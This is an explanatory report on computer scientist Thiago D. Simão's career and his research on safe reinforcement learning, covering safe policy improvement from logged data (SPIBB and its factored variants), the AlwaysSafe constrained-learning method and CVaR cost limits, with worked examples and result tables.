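# Thiago D. Simão: Career and Research on Safe Reinforcement Learning

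## Simão's career and the problem he works on

Thiago D. Simão is a Brazilian-born computer scientist and an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. He works on safe reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions collect the most reward over time. On his website, Simão describes safe RL as dealing with problems where an agent must reach some minimum performance and avoid catastrophes.

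A company that runs a hydroelectric dam might want to use RL to improve the rule that decides every hour how far to open the gates. Engineers wrote the current rule years ago, and a computer has logged each decision along with the water level and the electricity sold. An ordinary RL program would look for a better rule by opening the gates in ways nobody has tried, some of which would flood the valley. To avoid this, the program must either learn a new rule from the log without touching the gates, or experiment on the dam under a limit that keeps the water away from the villages. In the first case, the company wants to know that the new rule will not do worse than the old one. In the second, it wants the limit to hold from the first day, while the program is still learning. Much of Simão's research concerns one or the other of these guarantees.

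### The basic concepts

Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process (MDP). In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) builds an MDP from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) gives the reward for that action. For the dam, the state might be the water level and the inflow, the action a gate setting, and the reward the hour's revenue. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

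A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Here t is the step number, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. Someone who knows P and R can calculate the best policy, which is called planning. In RL, the agent does not know P or R and has to learn from experience.

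Online RL gets this experience by acting in the environment. Offline RL has only a fixed record of past decisions. The policy that made those decisions is called the behavior policy (in the dam example, the engineers' old rule). An offline program cannot test a promising policy by trying it, so a few lucky outcomes in the record can lead it to choose a bad one.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal, a safety cost, and limits its expected total to ĉ. The agent looks for the policy with the most reward within that limit. The thesis gives a small example. With probability p, the agent lands in a state where the only rewarding action also has a cost of 1; otherwise, it lands in a state where it can get the reward at no cost. If p is no larger than ĉ, the agent can take the costly action every time, but if p is larger, the optimal policy takes it with probability ĉ/p. With p = 0.5 and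 ĉ = 0.2, the agent takes the costly action 40% of the times it reaches that state, for an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is equal to ĉ.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but here the agent has to choose at random. The limit ĉ also holds only on average. In one run out of five, the agent incurs a cost of 1, which is five times ĉ. Simão and his Delft colleagues later examined whether the average is the right thing to bound.

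All of this assumes that the agent can observe the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it gets only incomplete or noisy information about the state, such as readings from a gauge that sticks. A good policy then generally needs memory, because situations that look the same may have different histories and call for different actions.

### From Lavras to Eindhoven

Simão comes from Santa Rita de Caldas in Brazil. Simão, in *short biography*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Federal University of Lavras and a master's degree from the University of São Paulo, under Leliane de Barros. In the thesis he thanks de Barros for introducing him to decision-making under uncertainty. (His earliest listed paper, from 2011, is about 3D games for distance education.)

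Simão's work in São Paulo was on planning with a known model, and it often dealt with dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. For example, a robot might fall down the stairs and be unable to continue. Planners commonly handle dead ends by maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, which treats the robot as having given up whenever it meets one. In *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help* (2018), Ignasi Andrés, de Barros, Denis Mauá and Simão let the robot call a person instead. They added enough human actions to the model that some policy always reaches the goal, then considered two ways to keep the calls rare. The first minimizes the probability of ever asking for help, and the second adds a finite penalty for the first request and minimizes the expected total cost. They show that the two criteria agree once the penalty is large enough, and report experiments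 on standard planning problems of reasonable size.

That paper does not involve learning, but it already includes the idea that an agent may need outside help to stay safe. Five years later, the thesis lists a human or software teacher as one way to keep a learning agent safe, and cites the robot paper on how to reduce the teacher's work.

After São Paulo, Simão moved to Delft University of Technology for a PhD with Matthijs Spaan in the Algorithmics group. He was there by October 2017, when he presented a poster at a faculty PhD event. The Dutch research council NWO funded the project through a program on energy systems, and Rob Stikkelman was the second supervisor. Spaan, now professor of Reliable AI Algorithms, describes his recent focus as RL algorithms for safe and robust decisions. At Delft, Simão picked up the approach he takes in most of his later papers, which use methods from planning,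 where the structure of the problem is known, to reduce the data needed for learning.

In May 2019 he began an internship at Microsoft Research Montreal with Romain Laroche and Rémi Tachet des Combes, two of the three inventors of SPIBB, a method for improving a policy from recorded data. Simão had presented an extension of SPIBB with Spaan that January. He then wrote a paper with Laroche and Tachet des Combes on the case where only the old policy's decisions were recorded, not the policy itself.

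Simão also had a link to Radboud University in Nijmegen before he worked there. Nils Jansen, who led the group there, co-authored AlwaysSafe with him, a method for learning without breaking safety constraints, which a conference accepted in December 2020. Two months later, Simão gave an invited talk about it at the seminar of Radboud's software science department. He became a postdoc in that department while finishing his thesis, whose acknowledgements name six members of Jansen's group he was already working with. He defended the thesis in Delft on 16 January 2023. One of the examiners was Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire, and the thesis cites his earlier work on reliable offline RL as a starting point.

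Jansen's group brought formal methods, the mathematical checking of models. A model checker calculates whether a stated property holds, or how probable it is, over every run that the model allows, not just a sample of them. One such property is that a robot never enters a stairwell. Dennis Gross, Simão, Jansen and Guillermo Pérez used model checking in 2023 to study attacks on trained agents. Their attacker adds noise to what the agent observes, and may aim to break a particular property of its behavior as well as to lower its reward. The paper gives a measure of how much an attack changes such a property, and a way to check how well a policy withstands the attack.

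The results of model checking apply only to the model, which may be wrong. Thom Badings, Simão, Marnix Suilen and Jansen addressed this problem in a position paper published in the same year. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is not knowing the probabilities. Rolling an untested die involves both kinds, but testing it thoroughly removes the epistemic uncertainty. A standard MDP handles aleatoric uncertainty but, they argue, has no robust way to express epistemic uncertainty.

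Simão has kept working with both groups. His co-authors from Delft include Spaan, as well as Qisong Yang and Simon Tindemans, with whom he wrote several papers. His frequent co-authors from Nijmegen are Jansen, Suilen, Badings, Merlijn Krale and Maris Galesloot. He also works with a third group at the University of Verona, where he lectured on RL in December 2022 and May 2024. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) was the first in a series of papers with that group. The series, whose co-authors also include Edoardo Zorzi and Alessandro Farinelli, had reached a third paper by November 2025. He and Jansen have also worked with Cevahir Koprulu and Ufuk Topcu in Austin, Texas, on curricula, which are sequences of training tasks that grow harder, first for rare and risky tasks and then for agents under safety constraints.

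Simão joined TU/e's Data and AI cluster in October 2023. TU/e lists robustness, safety, fairness and trust among the cluster's research topics. A month earlier, ORLEANS, a project on offline RL for sustainable transport at sea, had received a funding voucher. On its page *Performance, cost, and risk*, the Dutch predictive maintenance project PrimaVera lists Jansen and Simão as the contacts for a set of safe RL methods.

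In late 2024, TU/e advertised a four-year position under Simão's supervision, *PhD on safe reinforcement learning in partially observable settings*, with a closing date of 22 December. The advertisement sought candidates eager to work on AI safety. The project aimed to develop an agent with few sensors that can still operate safely in an unknown environment. It proposed learning a model of the world devoted to safety, either from the agent's own experience or from data collected by another agent. This goes beyond AlwaysSafe, which takes the safety model as given.

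His master's projects at TU/e approach the same problem in other ways. One proposal is to learn from incomplete, noisy records, assuming somebody can label them afterwards with the true hidden state. Another project was about keeping an agent safe when it moves from its training environment to a different one, and the suggested method was to train it under deliberate attack.

Simão has also done a good deal of the service work usual in an academic career. He helped organize BeNeRL, the Belgian and Dutch workshop on RL, in 2018 and again in 2025, when TU/e hosted it, and was an invited speaker there in 2024. He lists work as an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (2024 and 2025), ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026). NeurIPS named him a top area chair in 2025. He also joined the program committees of the main track and the AI alignment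 track for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

### What he argues for

The thesis opens with the claim that technology "must be safe and reliable, otherwise, it will render itself useless". This argument is more about adoption than ethics. If a manager keeps an old policy for fear that a new one will lose money, the algorithm that produced the new one has improved nothing. Simão pointed out in 2023 that the celebrated successes of RL, in board games, video games and robot simulations, all took place in simulated environments, where mistakes harm nobody. One option is to train in a simulator and transfer the result to the real system, but small errors in the simulator can then grow into large losses.

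He acknowledges that his own evidence has the same limitation. The thesis contains no experiments on real applications, because a statistically significant result might take an excessive number of trials. The closest substitute is a detailed simulation of a steel plant. This is awkward for research meant for deployment, and because much of the case for the methods depends on their mathematical guarantees, those guarantees deserve a close reading.

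The guarantees in turn depend on prior knowledge, and his most consistent view is that safety needs it. An agent that knows nothing about a floodgate can learn that opening it is dangerous only by opening it. The knowledge may be a teacher's advice, a set of states known to be safe, an expert's demonstrations or a cautious policy to start from. RL assumes very little about the world, and in his account safe RL has to move some way toward planning, which assumes a complete model.

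Simão accepts that the guarantee no longer holds if the expert is wrong, but he argues that stated assumptions at least let a decision-maker judge whether a method suits the application. He also questions his own field, noting that many methods for safe exploration start from a safe policy whose origin is not always clear. One source he suggests is a laboratory, where the agent may break the rules during training because someone can reset it. Several of his later papers follow up on that suggestion.

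He also wants designers to specify safety separately from reward. If a self-driving car earns reward only for arriving quickly, it will speed; if the designer subtracts a penalty for danger, the designer has to guess how large it should be. In the small CMDP above, no fixed penalty per unit of cost can replace the ceiling. If the penalty is below 1, the agent always takes the costly action and exceeds the ceiling. If it is above 1, the agent never takes that action and wastes the allowance. At exactly 1, the agent is indifferent, so the penalty doesn't make it take the costly action 40% of the time, as a separate constraint would. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it is tolerable.

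That person is usually not an RL researcher. At the end of his thesis, Simão writes that he expects deployment to require domain experts and RL researchers to work out together which assumptions are reasonable for the problem at hand. He leaves open how to trade safety against fairness, privacy, transparency and security. His listed talks are technical, and no talk or interview in which he discusses wider AI risk or governance has been found.

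## Improving a policy from recorded data

Researchers call the task of improving a policy from a log, without risking a worse one, safe policy improvement (SPI). If π is the behavior policy and π′ the new one, an algorithm meets the SPI criterion when

Pr( V(π′) ≥ V(π) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the company will tolerate, and δ is the probability it accepts of losing more. With δ = 0.05, the loss must stay within ζ for at least 95% of the logs the old policy might have produced.

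"Safe" here is judged only against the old policy. If the dam's old rule floods the valley twice a year, a new rule that does the same can still meet the criterion. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use the log to estimate the worst-case risk of each action and remove the dangerous ones before improving the policy, but they must first be told which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. An algorithm that always returns the old policy also meets the criterion, so the hard part is improving the policy while still meeting it.

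### SPIBB

The obvious way to use a log is to estimate the transition probabilities from it and plan as if the estimates were correct, but a few lucky outcomes can then mislead the planner. Planning this way is provably safe if every state-action pair appears often enough in the log, but logs rarely satisfy that condition. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found that it gave only a trivial guarantee in all their experiments. Their own method, SPIBB, allows some pairs to be rare:

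1. For each state s and action a, count how often the old policy took a in s. Estimate P(s′ | s, a) as the share of those times that led to s′.
2. Mark every pair that appears fewer than m times.
3. For the marked pairs, copy the old policy, so that π′(a | s) = π(a | s).
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until the policy stops changing.

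Suppose at some water level the old rule closes the gates 50% of the time, opens them halfway 40% and opens them fully 10%, and the log contains only four full openings. SPIBB keeps full opening at 10%, whether or not it is a good idea, and moves the other 90% to closing or half-opening, whichever looks better.

Laroche and colleagues proved that the resulting policy meets the SPI criterion. Simão gives the threshold in his thesis as

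m = (2/ε²) log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and log is the natural logarithm. The symbol ε stands for the largest acceptable error in the estimated transition probabilities of one pair, added up over all possible next states. The tolerated loss then comes out as

ζ = 4εVmax/(1 − γ) − (estimated value of π′ − estimated value of π)

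where Vmax is the largest possible return in absolute value. If the estimated improvement is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. This variant has no safety proof, but in their experiments it was safer than the version that has one.

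A fixed threshold is rather crude. With m = 50, an action seen 49 times must keep its old probability, while the probability of one seen 50 times can change freely. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replaced the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, weights each change in an action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, so the policy can change a lot where data are plentiful and a little where they are scarce. Soft-SPIBB did better than earlier methods in their tests, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that the published algorithms are not provably safe and proposed a version that is. In that paper's experiments, the safety guarantees became helpful only with huge amounts of data.

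### Using the structure of the problem

Simão's first contribution to SPI was a method that needs less data. SPIBB treats every state as unrelated to the others, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

His thesis explains the alternative with three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature depends only on the current temperatures of those two rooms. SPIBB would treat temperatures of 18, 20 and 15 degrees as one state and 18, 20 and 22 degrees as another, and learn about each separately. But an algorithm can pool the data from both states to predict the first room's next temperature.

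Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, built this idea into SPIBB. They call the variables that affect a given variable its parents. Their algorithm keeps a separate count for each combination of a variable, an action and the values of the parents. It copies the old policy for a state-action pair unless every count relevant to that pair reaches

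mᵢ = (2|X|²/ε²) log( |Q| 2^|dom(X)| / δ )

Here |X| is the number of variables, |dom(X)| is the number of values a variable can take, and |Q| is the number of combinations the algorithm has to count. The factor |X|² comes from splitting the problem into separate variables. Their errors add up, so each error has to be |X| times smaller.

SysAdmin, a standard test problem, illustrates the difference between the two bounds. Eight machines form a ring, each either working or down, and at each step an administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. This gives 256 states and 9 actions. Each machine's next state depends on three parents, which are the current states of the machine itself and its two neighbors. The figures that follow are calculated from the two formulas with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and do not come from the papers.

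SPIBB needs about 37,600 samples for each of 2,304 state-action pairs, or 87 million in all. The factored version needs about 137,000 samples for each of 72 local cases (9 actions times the 8 possible conditions of three machines), or 9.9 million. That total does not need to be multiplied by eight, because each recorded step provides a sample for all eight machines. If the log covers every case evenly, the factored version needs roughly a ninth as much data. For a ring of 20 machines, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 19 million.

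Neither amount of data would give a useful guarantee, though. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in Simão's experiments, the error term in ζ is 40 Vmax, but the values of two policies can never differ by more than 2 Vmax. Reducing the error term even to 2 Vmax would require an ε of 0.005, which takes 400 times as much data.

The experiments used far lower thresholds. In one of them, a simulated taxi works in a problem with 500 states and 6 actions. These are the results in Simão's thesis for logs of 50 trajectories, where a trajectory is one recorded run of up to 200 steps:

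| Policy | Average return | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Ordinary learner, no safeguard | −16.43 | −27.24 |
| SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Factored learner, no safeguard | 5.56 | −4.71 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.94 | −9.72 |

Factored SPIBB already beat the old policy with 20 trajectories, whereas SPIBB needed 50 to show any improvement. Most of the gain came from factoring. The factored learner without a safeguard did much better than factored SPIBB, and even its 1st percentile was above factored SPIBB's average. It fell below the old policy only when the log held very few trajectories. The safeguard is meant for that case, but the owner of a log may be unable to tell whether it has enough trajectories to do without one.

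Simão chose the thresholds by searching for the smallest values that kept the algorithms safe in each problem. These were 10 to 50 observations, whereas the proved bounds require tens of thousands or more even at ε = 0.1. A company with only a log could not run this search, because it involves trying out the resulting policies. The theorem does not cover experiments with thresholds this low, so they are evidence only for the method with a well-chosen threshold.

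Factoring also helps when the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, which may matter more in practice than the saving in data. Hand-written rules often work this way. The log then contains no other action for that state, so SPIBB can only copy the rule. Factored SPIBB can still learn about a missing action if the log contains it in another state where the relevant variables had the same values. Simão tested this in SysAdmin with an old policy that always took the second-best action, and only the factored algorithms improved on it.

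All this requires someone to specify which variables affect which. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, Simão and Spaan (2019) instead let the algorithm find each variable's parents, the variables that affect it, from the log, given only a limit on how many parents a variable can have. They tested two existing ways of doing so. Structure Learning (SL) accepts a set of parents once adding other variables makes no real difference to the prediction. The k-meteorologists algorithm compares the predictions of candidate sets and, after two candidates have disagreed often enough, drops the one with the larger squared error. Either method can return "I do not know" when data are scarce. The algorithm then copies the old policy, which is why the safety proof carries over.

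In a simulated stock-trading problem, factored SPIBB found the optimal policy after about 50 trajectories when given the correct structure. It needed about 200 when it learned the structure with k-meteorologists, and ordinary SPIBB needed 10,000. In the taxi problem, by contrast, both structure-learning versions were slightly more cautious than ordinary SPIBB. That problem has only four variables, and a table of each variable's parents does not describe its dynamics particularly well.

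### When the old policy is unknown

SPIBB has to copy the old policy, which is a problem if the policy was never written down. A hospital, for example, may have records of what its doctors prescribed but no formula for how they decided. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the policy by counting how often each action was chosen in each state. If doctors chose a treatment 15 of the 20 times they saw a certain state, its estimated probability in that state is 75%. In states that never appear in the log, all actions get equal probabilities.

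They show that SPIBB with this estimate still improves on the true policy, at the price of an extra error of

(2Rmax/(1 − γ)) √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N )

Here Rmax is the largest reward, N is the number of trajectories, and the probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The error shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, regardless of their length, because steps within a trajectory depend on one another. One step of the proof is an informal argument that the log should match the estimate at least as closely as an independent log would, because the estimate comes from that log.

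This bound is also loose. In a problem with 50 states and 4 actions, with δ′ = 0.05, reducing the extra error to a tenth of the largest possible return, Rmax/(1 − γ), takes about 122,000 trajectories (again calculated from the formula). Simão and colleagues tested randomly generated problems of that size with 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and on average SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated policy than with the true one. Simão attributes this to random errors in the estimate. The new policy benefits when these errors favor good actions, and it can often avoid the states where they favor bad ones. With the smallest logs, however, the worst runs did worse with the estimated policy than with the true one.

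They also tested a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so that exact counting is impossible. They estimated the old policy either with a neural network or by counting similar states together. The table shows the average return over 1,000 logs of each size, and in brackets the share of new policies that beat the old policy's average:

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
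|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| SPIBB, true policy | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB, neural estimate | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| SPIBB, count estimate | 2.23 (51.4%) | 2.75 (93.0%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, true policy | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Soft-SPIBB, count estimate | 2.66 (78.5%) | 3.45 (98.0%) |
| Reward penalty for rare actions | 0.37 (0.6%) | 3.16 (87.6%) |
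| Double DQN, ordinary deep RL | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |

The estimates were poor. Flying the helicopter with them directly gave average returns between 1.22 and 1.88, well below the original policy, yet Soft-SPIBB lost little by relying on them when it had 10,000 steps. With 3,000 steps, it still did far better than methods that never use the original policy, but more than one in five new policies failed to beat the original policy's average, which a company would probably not consider safe. The theorem covers only problems with finitely many states, so it does not apply here.

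### A simulated steel plant

In 2020, Kosiorek carried out the steel-plant test described in Simão's thesis. Ladles of molten scrap pass through stations for melting, decarburization, refining and casting. The plant has to cast certain batches one after another, but the time each station takes varies at random. The simulator used in the test came with a simple rule for when to launch the next ladle, based on the time since the last launch.

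Kosiorek used this rule as the behavior policy. Both SPIBB and the factored version steadily improved on it, with a better yield and less idle time, although the thesis gives no figures.

The test also exposed a flaw in the theory, which assumes that the old policy specifies what to do in every state. An engineer who writes a rule by hand considers only the situations that the rule leads to. If the new policy launches a ladle at a different moment, the plant may enter a state that the old rule doesn't cover, and SPIBB has nothing to copy. The same problem is likely wherever people wrote the old policy.

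A second difficulty was that the launching rule made the state space much larger. The rule depends on the time since the last launch, so the state has to include that time even if a better policy would not need it. Simão advises modeling a process as an MDP early, so that engineers can write their first rule in terms of the same states. He also suggests that anyone planning to use offline RL collect data with a policy that tries a wider range of actions.

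### Tighter bounds and larger problems

The term 2^|S| is the main reason SPIBB's bound requires so much data. In the eight-machine ring, it accounts for about 177 of the logarithm's total of 188. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), which Simão co-wrote, tightened the bound without requiring knowledge of the problem's structure. The proof transforms the data and the model into a form that allows a sharper estimate of the error, and the company doesn't have to collect anything new. On standard test problems, the method significantly reduced the data SPIBB needs. Others have continued to look for ways to reduce this requirement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), for example, uses known relations between transition probabilities.

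SPIBB is also limited by computing time, because it calculates an action for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. The MCTS-SPIBB algorithm of Castellini and colleagues plans only for the state the agent is currently in. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from that state and concentrates on the promising ones, but it keeps the old probabilities for rarely tried actions. Castellini and colleagues proved that the algorithm's choices converge to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. On three standard test problems, it handled much larger versions than SPIBB could. It reduces the computation needed but not the amount of data, since it approximates the same policy.

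The number of actions also grows quickly with several agents. Ten delivery drones with five moves each have nearly 10 million joint moves, too many for a tree search to try them all. In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) split the value of a joint move into parts that each involve only a few agents. They adapted Max-Plus, a method for finding a good joint move from such parts, to respect SPIBB's limits on rarely tried actions. They tested this on multi-agent SysAdmin and drone delivery problems too large for earlier SPI methods.

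*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (2025), by Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, added SDP-SPIBB, which keeps SPIBB's original method of calculation but updates only the relevant part of the state space. In tests on four problems, SDP-SPIBB and MCTS-SPIBB both scaled well beyond the original SPIBB.

These methods all work with separate states that an algorithm can count. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) proved related guarantees for agents that use neural networks to learn a model of the world, provided each update keeps the policy close to the current one. Their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on a set of 57 Atari games. However, it learns online, by playing, so it does not help a company that has only recorded data.

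## Learning without breaking safety constraints

A company with no useful log has to let the program experiment on the real system, so it needs a safety limit that holds while the program is still learning. Researchers usually express this limit in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which measures safety separately from reward.

*A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving* (2022) gives a practical reason to separate reward from cost. Kamran, Simão and colleagues trained a simulated car to merge into traffic. They showed that a reward carefully designed to balance safety and speed in one kind of traffic may no longer give the best behavior when the other drivers change, for example when fewer of them cooperate. With a simple reward and a separate cost, the car stayed safe and efficient across the different kinds of traffic without further changes to the reward. The evidence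 comes only from simulated merging, without a proof.

Even with a separate cost, an agent can behave unsafely while it learns. Many algorithms for CMDPs multiply the cost by a safety weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is well below the limit. The agent may end up with a safe policy, but it breaks the limit many times during training. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on the dam any of them could cause a flood. Some algorithms have a proven bound on the total excess cost during training, but Simão argues that even a small excess would be unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

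### AlwaysSafe

Simão, Jansen and Spaan designed AlwaysSafe (2021) to learn without ever exceeding its safety limits. It relies on the observation that safety often depends on only a few of the variables that matter for reward. The engineers at the dam may know exactly how the gates and the inflow affect the water level, but not how the price of electricity will change. If the price has no effect on the water level, a model of flooding can leave the price out.

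The method works as follows:

1. An expert supplies a small CMDP, the safety model, that contains only the variables relevant to the cost. To find them, the expert starts with the variables that affect the cost directly, adds the variables that affect those, and continues until there is nothing to add.
2. The program estimates the full model from its experience so far and puts an interval around each transition probability. All the models that fit these intervals form the uncertainty set.
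3. The program solves a linear program, which maximizes a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are how often the agent will take each action in each state at each step. The program assumes the most favorable rewards and transition probabilities that the data allow, which encourages exploration, but it calculates the expected cost with the expert's safety model.
4. The solution yields two policies. The abstract policy looks only at the safety variables. The full policy looks at everything.
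5. A second linear program searches the uncertainty set for the model in which the full policy has the highest expected cost. If even that cost is within the limit ĉ, the agent runs the full policy for one episode.
6. If the cost is too high, the program tightens the limit in proportion to the excess and returns to step 3. It falls back on the abstract policy when no policy can meet the tightened limit, or when the limit drops below a floor that the designer has set.

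The expert may merge two full states into one state of the safety model only if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each merged state. The abstract policy then has the same expected cost in the safety model as in the real environment. Simão uses this to prove that the abstract policy stays within ĉ however little the program knows about everything else. The full policy runs only if it is safe in every model in the uncertainty set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. AlwaysSafe therefore keeps its expected cost within the limit throughout training with at least that probability.

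The proof covers only safety, and Simão's evidence that AlwaysSafe eventually finds the best policy comes from experiments. For a simpler algorithm that always runs the full policy, and can therefore be unsafe, he only conjectures a bound on the reward it loses while learning.

### A worked example

The small CMDP from the beginning of this report shows why the agent needs both policies. Suppose the agent now reaches the first of its two possible states with probability p = 0.9, and the limit ĉ is 0.1. One action has a cost of 1 in both states. It earns a reward of 1 in the first state, while the free action earns that reward in the second. The safety model combines the two states into one because the costly action has the same cost in both.

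An agent given the value of p would take the costly action in the first state with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Its expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.1, exactly the limit. Its expected reward would be 0.1 from the first state plus 0.1 from the second, or 0.20.

The abstract policy cannot tell the states apart, so it takes the costly action 10% of the time in both. Its cost is 0.1 for any value of p. But it incurs some of that cost in the second state, where the costly action earns nothing, so it earns only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

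Suppose the data place p between 0.8 and 1. An optimistic program plans with p = 0.8, because that makes the costly state look rarer. It chooses the costly action with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the limit.

AlwaysSafe would reject this policy because its cost would be 0.125 at p = 1. Repeated tightening lowers the limit toward 0.08, where the program's policy takes the costly action with probability 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. The cost of that policy is at most 0.1 for every p in the interval. The table compares the four policies at the true p of 0.9, with figures calculated from the formulas in Simão's thesis.

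| Policy | Chance of costly action in first state | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 0.111 | 0.1000 | 0.2000 |
| Abstract policy | 0.100 | 0.1000 | 0.1800 |
| Optimistic policy, assuming p = 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| Full policy after tightening | 0.100 | 0.0900 | 0.1900 |

The tightened policy collects more reward than the abstract one because it never takes the costly action in the second state. As more data narrow the interval around 0.9, the tightened policy approaches the best safe policy.

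### Experiments and limits

Simão tested AlwaysSafe on five small problems and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the two-step problem above, the version that tightens the limit reached the best safe policy without breaking the constraint. A version that tests the full policy but never tightens the limit never switched from the abstract policy. A third version, which always planned with 90% of the limit, switched to the full policy after about 500 episodes but never reached the best reward.

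AlwaysSafe differed most clearly from rival methods in cliff walking, where an agent must cross a grid of four rows and six columns without falling off an edge. Each step in the row beside the cliff counts 2 toward a safety limit of 2 per episode, and each step one row further away counts 1. The best safe policy chooses at random between two detours. Two rival methods that also learn a model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe stayed within it from the start and lost less reward while learning.

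This comparison gives AlwaysSafe an advantage, though. The agent's whole position matters for safety in this problem, so the expert's safety model is the complete transition model. AlwaysSafe started with that model and had to learn only the rewards, while the other algorithms had to learn both.

A harder test of exploration used a chain of 20 positions, with a small reward near the start and a large one at the end. The safety model left out one of the two variables. AlwaysSafe found the best policy without breaking the constraint, while two versions of Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm with no safety constraint, never found that policy.

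In another problem, a taxi must never run out of fuel, so the limit is zero. AlwaysSafe cannot tighten a limit of zero, and Simão tested only the abstract policy. That policy kept the taxi fueled but was not the best possible, because the safety model leaves out the passenger's location and destination. The other methods learned to do the job, but they ran out of fuel in early episodes. AlwaysSafe is least useful when the limit is zero, which is what many people would mean by safety.

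Early in training, tightening can also produce needlessly cautious policies. Setting a minimum value for the tightened limit makes the agent use the abstract policy instead. In a three-state problem, a minimum of about 90% of the original limit lost the least reward, but in the two-step problem lower minimums did better. Simão leaves open how to choose the minimum in advance.

The theorem depends on a correct safety model. If the engineers have misjudged how fast the reservoir fills, the abstract policy may be unsafe too, and the agent has no other safeguard. The experiments also used intervals that were narrower than the theory requires and did not depend on δ. The absence of violations is therefore encouraging but does not test the guarantee as stated.

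Size is another problem, because the linear program needs a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. For the ring of eight machines in the previous section, planning 20 steps ahead would take 256 × 9 × 256 × 20, or nearly 12 million, variables. Simão acknowledges that for some problems the program is too large to write down, and suggests approximating it or generating it piece by piece.

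### Bounding the expensive episodes

Even when AlwaysSafe works as intended, it limits only the average cost. A policy can meet such a limit and still exceed it in most episodes, as an example in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) shows. An agent makes two decisions per episode, and each time it can move for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 1.95. An ordinary constrained method might produce a policy that moves 90% of the time, for an average cost of 1.8. But that policy moves twice in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes, for a cost of 2, which is over the limit.

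Their method instead limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the highest-cost episodes. The designer chooses the fraction α of episodes to include. With α = 0.1, the average over the worst 10% of episodes must stay within the limit, and α = 1 gives the usual constraint. In the example, the worst 10% each have a cost of 2, so the policy violates the constraint. To satisfy it, the policy could move twice in at most 9.5% of episodes.

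WCSAC stands for worst-case soft actor-critic. In an actor-critic method, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate the reward and cost that will follow. The "soft" version also encourages some randomness, so that the agent keeps exploring. An ordinary safety critic estimates only the average future cost, Q. Yang and colleagues add an estimate of its variance, V, and assume that costs follow a normal distribution, which gives

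CVaR = Q + ( φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ) √V

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. For α = 0.1, the factor in front of √V is about 1.75. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 8, the average cost would have to be below about 11.

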